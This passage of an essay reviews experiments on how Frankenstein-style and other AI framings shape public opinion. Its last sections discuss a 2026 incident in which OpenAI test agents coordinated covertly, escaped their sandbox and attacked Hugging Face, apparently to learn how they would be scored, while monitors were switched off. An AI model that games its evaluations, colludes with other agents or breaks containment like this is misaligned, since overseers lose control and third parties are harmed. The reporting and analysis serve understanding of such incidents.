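Neither sentence made a reliable difference compared with no sentence. The experiment was too small to show that the frightening sentence had no effect. The drop from 2.50 to 2.41 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to +0.03. The experiment would have needed roughly 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size.

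The same people also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the Siri logo with an Amazon smart speaker, two friendly robots, or two menacing AIs from films. The menacing AIs were Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* series, and a Terminator, shown with the logo of Skynet, the system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves.

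The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who got the hopeful sentence with Siri and the smart speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who got the frightening sentence with the film villains. That gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with only about 120 people in each. Those two groups would differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. Still, the combined effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01), and the extremes are the ones we would expect. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may need words to interpret a picture.

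The frightening sentence contains little myth. It describes a bad ending but has no maker, ignored warning or creature. Researchers call this the Pandora's box or "Frankenstein's monster" frame, but the participants read neither name. The film pictures are closer to myth, since Skynet turns on humanity after its makers try to switch it off, and they had no measurable effect without the text. But the pictures don't tell that story, so someone who had never seen *The Terminator* would have seen only a robot.

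### Whole articles

One sentence may be too little to change anyone's mind. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis that came before the national survey, Obozintsev (2018) made four edited versions of a *New York Times* article about software that reads people's emotions, and gave 176 students one version each. The hopeful version described better medical treatment. The dark one described insurers raising fees for customers who show signs of depression, and employers reprimanding bored staff.

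The only effect was that students who read about both the benefits and the dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. That's possible, but chance would also explain it. She ran about 36 tests (three effects on each of about a dozen outcomes), and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about two to come out positive by chance. She also didn't check that the students had read the article.

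Most students mentioned threats to humanity when she asked what AI made them think of, whichever version they got. One answered "Robot apocalypse". She thinks these associations may be so ingrained that another worrying article adds nothing.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two larger experiments in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version of the article emphasized the benefits, and the other uncertainty, possible harm and accountability. The benefits version increased trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

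That figure applies only to articles that described the chatbot in neutral words. Some articles called it warm and empathetic, and others called it precise and objective. The statistical model estimates a separate adjustment for each:

neutral description: 0.43

warm description: 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03

precise description: 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05

The hopeful version's advantage therefore almost disappeared when the article gave the chatbot either sort of character. The advantage averaged about 0.14 points across all three. Silva Luna and colleagues think the descriptions may have reassured people who read about the risks, while people who read about the benefits didn't need reassuring.

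In the second experiment, 868 people read either a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a real chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article had no direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. The hopeful version made people less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect raised trust by only about 0.05 points.

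People's existing attitudes to AI, and their knowledge and use of it, mattered more than either article. Silva Luna and colleagues combined these into one score, and in the first experiment each extra point on that score was associated with 0.76 more points of trust. Some of this is circular, since people who like AI will probably also say they trust it. But it shows how much of an audience's opinion is formed before a speaker begins.

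### Machines that think and decide

Ball objects to the word "rogue", and Hou and colleagues tested the effect of such word choices between January and May 2026. They gave 718 Americans several pages of neutral articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that pick films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

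Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. To compare the two versions, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = P(results | wording matters) / P(results | wording makes no difference)

A value well above 1 supports an effect, a value well below 1 supports no effect, and a value near 1 is inconclusive. With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, which was about whether AI will become as good as human teachers.

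Three of the 12 outcomes concerned blame. Participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were in cases such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Reading about machines that think and decide didn't lead people to blame the machine more or the developer less. This is evidence against the claim that describing AI as a creature hides the decisions people made.

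It isn't a complete test of that claim, because the articles didn't describe the cases that participants judged, whereas a news report that calls a model rogue also explains what the model did. "Think" and "decide" are also much milder than the "true creatures" in Clark's speech.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, a set that Hou and colleagues call the Doomsday packet. One article compared AI's potential to "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37).

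The first result is more convincing because participants answered the same question both times. The questions about testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have led to gloomier answers regardless of what people had read. A comparison with the people who read neutral articles would address this problem, but the analysis covered only changes within the Doomsday group.

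The warnings made people think worse of AI, but the experiment was inconclusive on whether they also made people expect AI to escape its makers' control, as in the popular Frankenstein myth. With only 97 readers, it could easily have missed a modest change.

These readers also used more human terms when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they print, 2.671, is lower than one they call weak elsewhere. If the effect is real, frightening claims may lead people to talk about machines as creatures, the reverse of what critics usually worry about.

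Hou and colleagues conclude that people may be more sensitive to what a text claims than to the style of its language. A comparison with a myth involves both. Calling a model a golem is a choice of style, and adding that it will run wild unless someone switches it off is a claim. On this evidence, the claim would have most of the effect on what readers believe.

### Replacing one picture with another

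FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests of explicit metaphors. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to explain social issues, recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases in its data. It likes the word "echo" because people already use it in ordinary speech, though Echo was also a nymph in Greek myth. In survey experiments, the amplification metaphor helped people understand that AI isn't automatically objective and made them marginally more aware that biased systems can harm people of colour.

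Defining AI for people had a more striking effect on their fear. The institute told participants that AI is a program for finding patterns in large amounts of data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They apparently feared AI because they imagined it as a kind of person, which fits Asimov's diagnosis of the Frankenstein complex.

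But they may have been wrong to feel reassured. The broom in Soares's example floods the workshop without being aware of anything, and Clark said his own fears didn't depend on AI being conscious. The FrameWorks Institute counts the drop in fear as a success because it wants people to talk about discrimination and regulation. Its brief gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and people in a focus group may go along with whatever they have just been told.

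### Minutes, months and lifetimes

Bingaman, Obozintsev, Silva Luna and Hou all measured opinions in the same session as the message. None asked the same people again a week later, so we don't know whether even the small effects last.

The best longer-term evidence comes from the 2020 survey, because NORC interviewed 1,205 of the participants again about six months later. Brewer and colleagues found that how often people watched science fiction did not by itself predict how their support for AI changed, but how often they followed technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day became more favourable than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on the 0-to-4 scale. This may be because news coverage at the time used the social progress frame more often than the Pandora's box frame (55% against 33%), but people who seek out technology news may also warm to new technology for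 other reasons.

Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. On the model's estimates, each step up in viewing went with this much change in support:

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

Here "news" and "talk" are how often someone follows technology news and discusses technology with other people, from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). The result is +0.20 for someone who follows the news daily but rarely discusses technology, and −0.25 for someone who discusses technology daily but rarely follows the news. Probably few people are at either extreme, and the combinations explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later attitudes. But the pattern resembles the one with the film pictures, where the effect of a frightening image depended on what else people read.

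These studies may understate the stories' influence, because nearly every adult in a control group already knows the plot in which the robots take over. An experiment can only measure the effect of hearing it once more, which might be tiny even if growing up with the story had a large effect. The six-month study doesn't avoid this problem, because even people who rarely watch science fiction have picked up the plot.

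But for a researcher deciding whether to mention Frankenstein in a speech, the relevant effect is that of one more telling. The experiments suggest it would be small, probably a fraction of a point on a five-point scale, unless the speech also made detailed claims about harm. Even then, nobody has shown that the change would last beyond the day.

A direct test would give three groups of people different versions of the same researcher's warning. In one version he would compare his model to Frankenstein's creature, in another he would compare it to the golem of Prague, and in the third he would make no comparison. With about 540 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Bingaman and colleagues found. The investigators would question the same people again a month later.

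Future experiments should also measure what people want done about AI, because most existing ones measure only how favourably people view it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a "beast" were more inclined to punish. Similarly, the golem story might lead people to want an off switch, and Frankenstein might lead them to want to ban the research or hold the company responsible. A story could change which of these responses people prefer without changing their overall support for AI.

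## Whether the stories cause risks to be discounted

Even if a story barely changes an audience's opinion of AI, it could do harm by leading people to give a risk too little weight. They might dismiss a danger because it sounds like science fiction, neglect present harms because they are worrying about future ones, or decide that nobody can stop what is coming. Showing this requires evidence that the story affected people's judgement and that the judgement was wrong, since people may have good reasons for rating a risk as low.

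### Science fiction at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who later made the remark about Mars. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

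Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, wrote that popular novels and films fuelled fear of intelligent machines. One group of panellists suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

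A fear that comes from a novel can still be justified, but Horvitz and Selman don't say that the panel rejected these fears because of their origin. Their interim report doesn't explain why the scientists were comfortable. They do mention that AI researchers found the field's progress "somewhat disappointing". In 2009 it was reasonable to conclude from this that dangerous machines were a long way off, but not that they would never arrive.

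Discussion continued despite the panel's scepticism. The panel wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Horvitz later wrote, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, that the study, a much longer project, had its roots in the panel.

Nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control, so the panel's main prediction hasn't failed. But its reassurance is hard to accept after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI now says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

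A separate group of panellists, who worked on shorter-term problems, came closer to describing what happened. They imagined malicious software that could learn, reason and take damaging actions in a "potentially secretive manner", and recommended research before anyone had evidence of such attacks. But they expected criminals or hostile governments to direct the software, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident combined the kind of attack this group took seriously with the loss of control that the other group doubted. The panel made that combination easy to miss by separating radical long-term outcomes from practical short-term ones.

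People outside the field have been more openly scornful. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a 2023 *Washington Post* article for calling extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoting critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains that Emma Hoes, a political scientist, used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced a study of such warnings. These labels show that people associate the risk with fiction, but not that anyone would have taken it more seriously otherwise, since people also use scornful labels after they have made up their minds.

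In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think that films do have this effect. They say films such as *The Terminator* help audiences picture a loss of control, but the killer robots and charismatic heroes make it seem a matter for superhero villains rather than policy. They didn't test this. They also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so the films evidently haven't made the idea seem ridiculous to most of the public. To find out whether the films have led some of the other 40% to discount the danger, researchers could give people the same warning with or without a reference to *The Terminator*, then ask how likely they think the danger is. The experiment with pictures of Skynet came close, but it measured support for AI rather than belief in the danger.

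### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's harms

According to the displacement thesis, attention to catastrophic AI risks reduces concern about harms happening now, such as wrongful arrests. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested how stories might contribute to this displacement. The scholar said that books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories that make advanced AI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean advanced AI is where the greatest risk lies.

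Others worry about what governments will neglect. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article adds that rich countries may try to prevent future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering in poorer ones. This is a good argument if time and money are limited, because a committee that spends them on extinction has less of both for problems such as facial recognition.

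The best test so far studied the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

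Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the displacement thesis were right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms.

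| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
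| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *p*-values allow for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance. Only one of the seven effects is negative, and it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It might have been a real sign of displacement, but it didn't recur when they asked the question again in Study 3. Working back from the unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the Study 3 effect. Any displacement in that study was therefore probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

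People in Study 3 also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs.

But participants in the experiments didn't have to choose between risks. They could give both extinction and wrongful arrest a 9, whereas a legislator has to decide which bill to debate, a funder which grant to pay for, and a laboratory which problem to give its best engineers. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study any of these people. Researchers could test the thesis on them by checking whether hearings and grants on present harms fell as those on catastrophe rose, and whether they fell further than in countries where catastrophe got less attention. Like the earlier framing experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's can't measure the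 effect of years of coverage.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

When people have to rank the risks, extinction tends to rank below the others. A campaigner who wants to avert a catastrophe therefore has more reason to fear that other risks will draw attention away than one who wants to protect jobs. The test asked which message would move people to act, so it doesn't show that they think extinction is unlikely or unimportant. The wording also matters a great deal because each theme had only three messages. A single line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The test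 also can't show that laws passed to protect jobs and children would reduce the catastrophic risks, which the paper assumes when it recommends campaigning on those issues.

The two kinds of worry can also support each other. In the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), Stuart Russell cites, in one sentence, chatbots that he says have encouraged suicide and agents that commit crimes by themselves. He concludes from both that governments should make companies show that a product is safe before they release it.

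### If nobody can stop it

In Hesiod, nobody can put the troubles back into Pandora's jar. Someone who thinks of AI this way might reason that somebody will eventually build a dangerous system and that nobody will be able to recall it. A company that holds back would then only be letting a less careful rival build it first. Sutton doesn't rely on any myth to conclude that succession is inevitable, and Hinton's "normal excuse" is the same reasoning applied to the past. A tale of unstoppable creation could still make the conclusion feel natural.

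Not all of the stories encourage resignation. The rabbi unmakes the golem, the sorcerer stops the broom, and Victor Frankenstein destroys the companion he is making for his creature. Only some versions of the popular Frankenstein myth suggest that the machines will win whatever anyone does.

There is very little evidence that a story has made anybody give up on restraint. The closest evidence is from surveys and focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Respondents tended to see technological change as something that happens to them, and those who cared deeply about jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. That is a kind of resignation, but it is about work and doesn't seem to involve a myth. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement. People may have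 despaired, but they may also have disbelieved the warnings or had more urgent concerns.

Newspaper columnists have complained about fatalism without becoming fatalistic themselves. In The Alpena News' *AI bots are busting loose. Have we seen this movie before?* (2026), Clarence Page says that AI executives respond to fears about jobs by telling people to get ready, and asks whether the rest of us get a choice. The Los Angeles Times column rejects the "narrative that there's no stopping now" and calls for a pause. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, wants a slowdown or a pause, and thinks companies will agree to slow down only if the law makes them liable for harm. All three had just described an alarming incident, which made them keener on restraint, though columnists are more inclined than most people to think something should be done.

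OpenAI's conduct after the break-in also counts against a simple version of the argument. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold at what it called "significant cost". OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run restarted on 28 August. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. By then Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for slower development, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

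OpenAI's pause is evidence against the idea that frightening stories about AI make restraint seem pointless, since the people who tell these stories most often should then have been the last to pause. OpenAI paused even though it predicts that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as its own, which is one premise of the argument for giving up on restraint.

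But a company can pause for two weeks just to fix its security and still believe that nobody can stop AI in the end. A harder test would be whether a company gives up a system for good, or whether rivals agree to wait for each other. Biologists agreed to such a wait in the 1970s. Horvitz and Selman note that the 1975 meeting at Asilomar took place amid a recent moratorium on recombinant DNA research, though they mention it to explain why AI in 2009 didn't need anything so drastic.

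### What people called the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using versions with weaker safeguards than customers get. Agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for each other and reached the internet, and some attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve honestly. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

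OpenAI's own wording changed considerably in five weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident", without specifying in the title who had broken into whose systems. On 26 August, it called the agents' actions misaligned, described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said the incident should never have happened.

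The August account describes several kinds of failure. Training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating. OpenAI's monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. The post's most quotable phrase, that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", is true but leaves out that people decided to run the tests without the monitors.

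METR says much less about management because its investigation didn't cover it. OpenAI's investigation process and plans to fix the problem were out of scope, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. These limits partly answer Ball's complaint that the report gave job titles only to the agents. METR is fairly careful about motives, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by curiosity about the scoring. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote more freely in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident "absolutely wild" and a warning shot that might be the last.

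Some press coverage focused on the machine's intentions. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) was subtitled "Have we lost control?", and its summary described OpenAI's technology as having "a mind of its own". But articles with dramatic headlines weren't always dramatic themselves. In *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN on how a model "went rogue", then compared the test to research on dangerous viruses and explained that OpenAI hadn't fully cut off its test environment from the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) began with what the company had missed. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, a Georgetown University researcher said OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy".

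Commentators who wanted a story mostly chose films other than *Frankenstein*. Page thought of *Metropolis*, *2001* and *The Terminator*, and mentioned others who had compared the agents to the thieves in *Ocean's Eleven*. He suspected that AI companies like such comparisons because they make negligence look like proof of the models' power. The American Conservative's *What Masters of Horror Can Teach Us About AI* uses the 1931 *Frankenstein* to criticize the whole industry and to argue that some limits shouldn't be crossed. It doesn't discuss the break-in. The film is useful for raising the question of whether anyone should build such models, which the technical reports never address, but it can't help an engineer find out which safeguard failed.

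| Description | What it brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A "security incident" (OpenAI, July) | Containment that failed, and the repair | Why the agents attacked anyone |
| Misalignment and a "warning shot" (OpenAI, August) | Training, missing monitors and missed signals | Much about who decided to accept the risk |
| Agents with projects and coordinators (METR) | How the agents worked together, and why | How OpenAI managed the tests |
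| A machine with "a mind of its own" (The Week) | The machine's supposed motives | The weakened safeguards |
| "A little sloppy" (IT Brew) | Choices by OpenAI's staff | How resourceful the agents were |
| Karloff's *Frankenstein* (The American Conservative) | The decision to build AI at all | The causes of any particular accident |

Other writers chose comparisons that don't involve a creature. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, used the worm that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It had no mind or motive, but it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The comparison shows how software can do damage that its maker didn't intend, but Morris had written the worm to spread, while OpenAI's agents worked out their own route. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, objects to an essay in which Dwarkesh Patel described the agents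 as "giddy with excitement", and would prefer something like a plane crash report. METR later proposed something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside investigators would examine which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether a particular training run had taught them to misbehave.

Several writers reject the film version without discounting the risk. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* says there has been no "Skynet moment", because the models were pursuing goals the tests had set, but warns that criminals could use the same abilities. In *Rogue AI*, Furze (2026) argues that none of the recent incidents involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry us.

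Higgins (2026) says in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents weren't really "cheating" or "hacking", but following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block. He is right that the restrictions were poor, but some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others saw what was happening on the message board and refused to take part. Both groups had the same restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain why only some agents joined.
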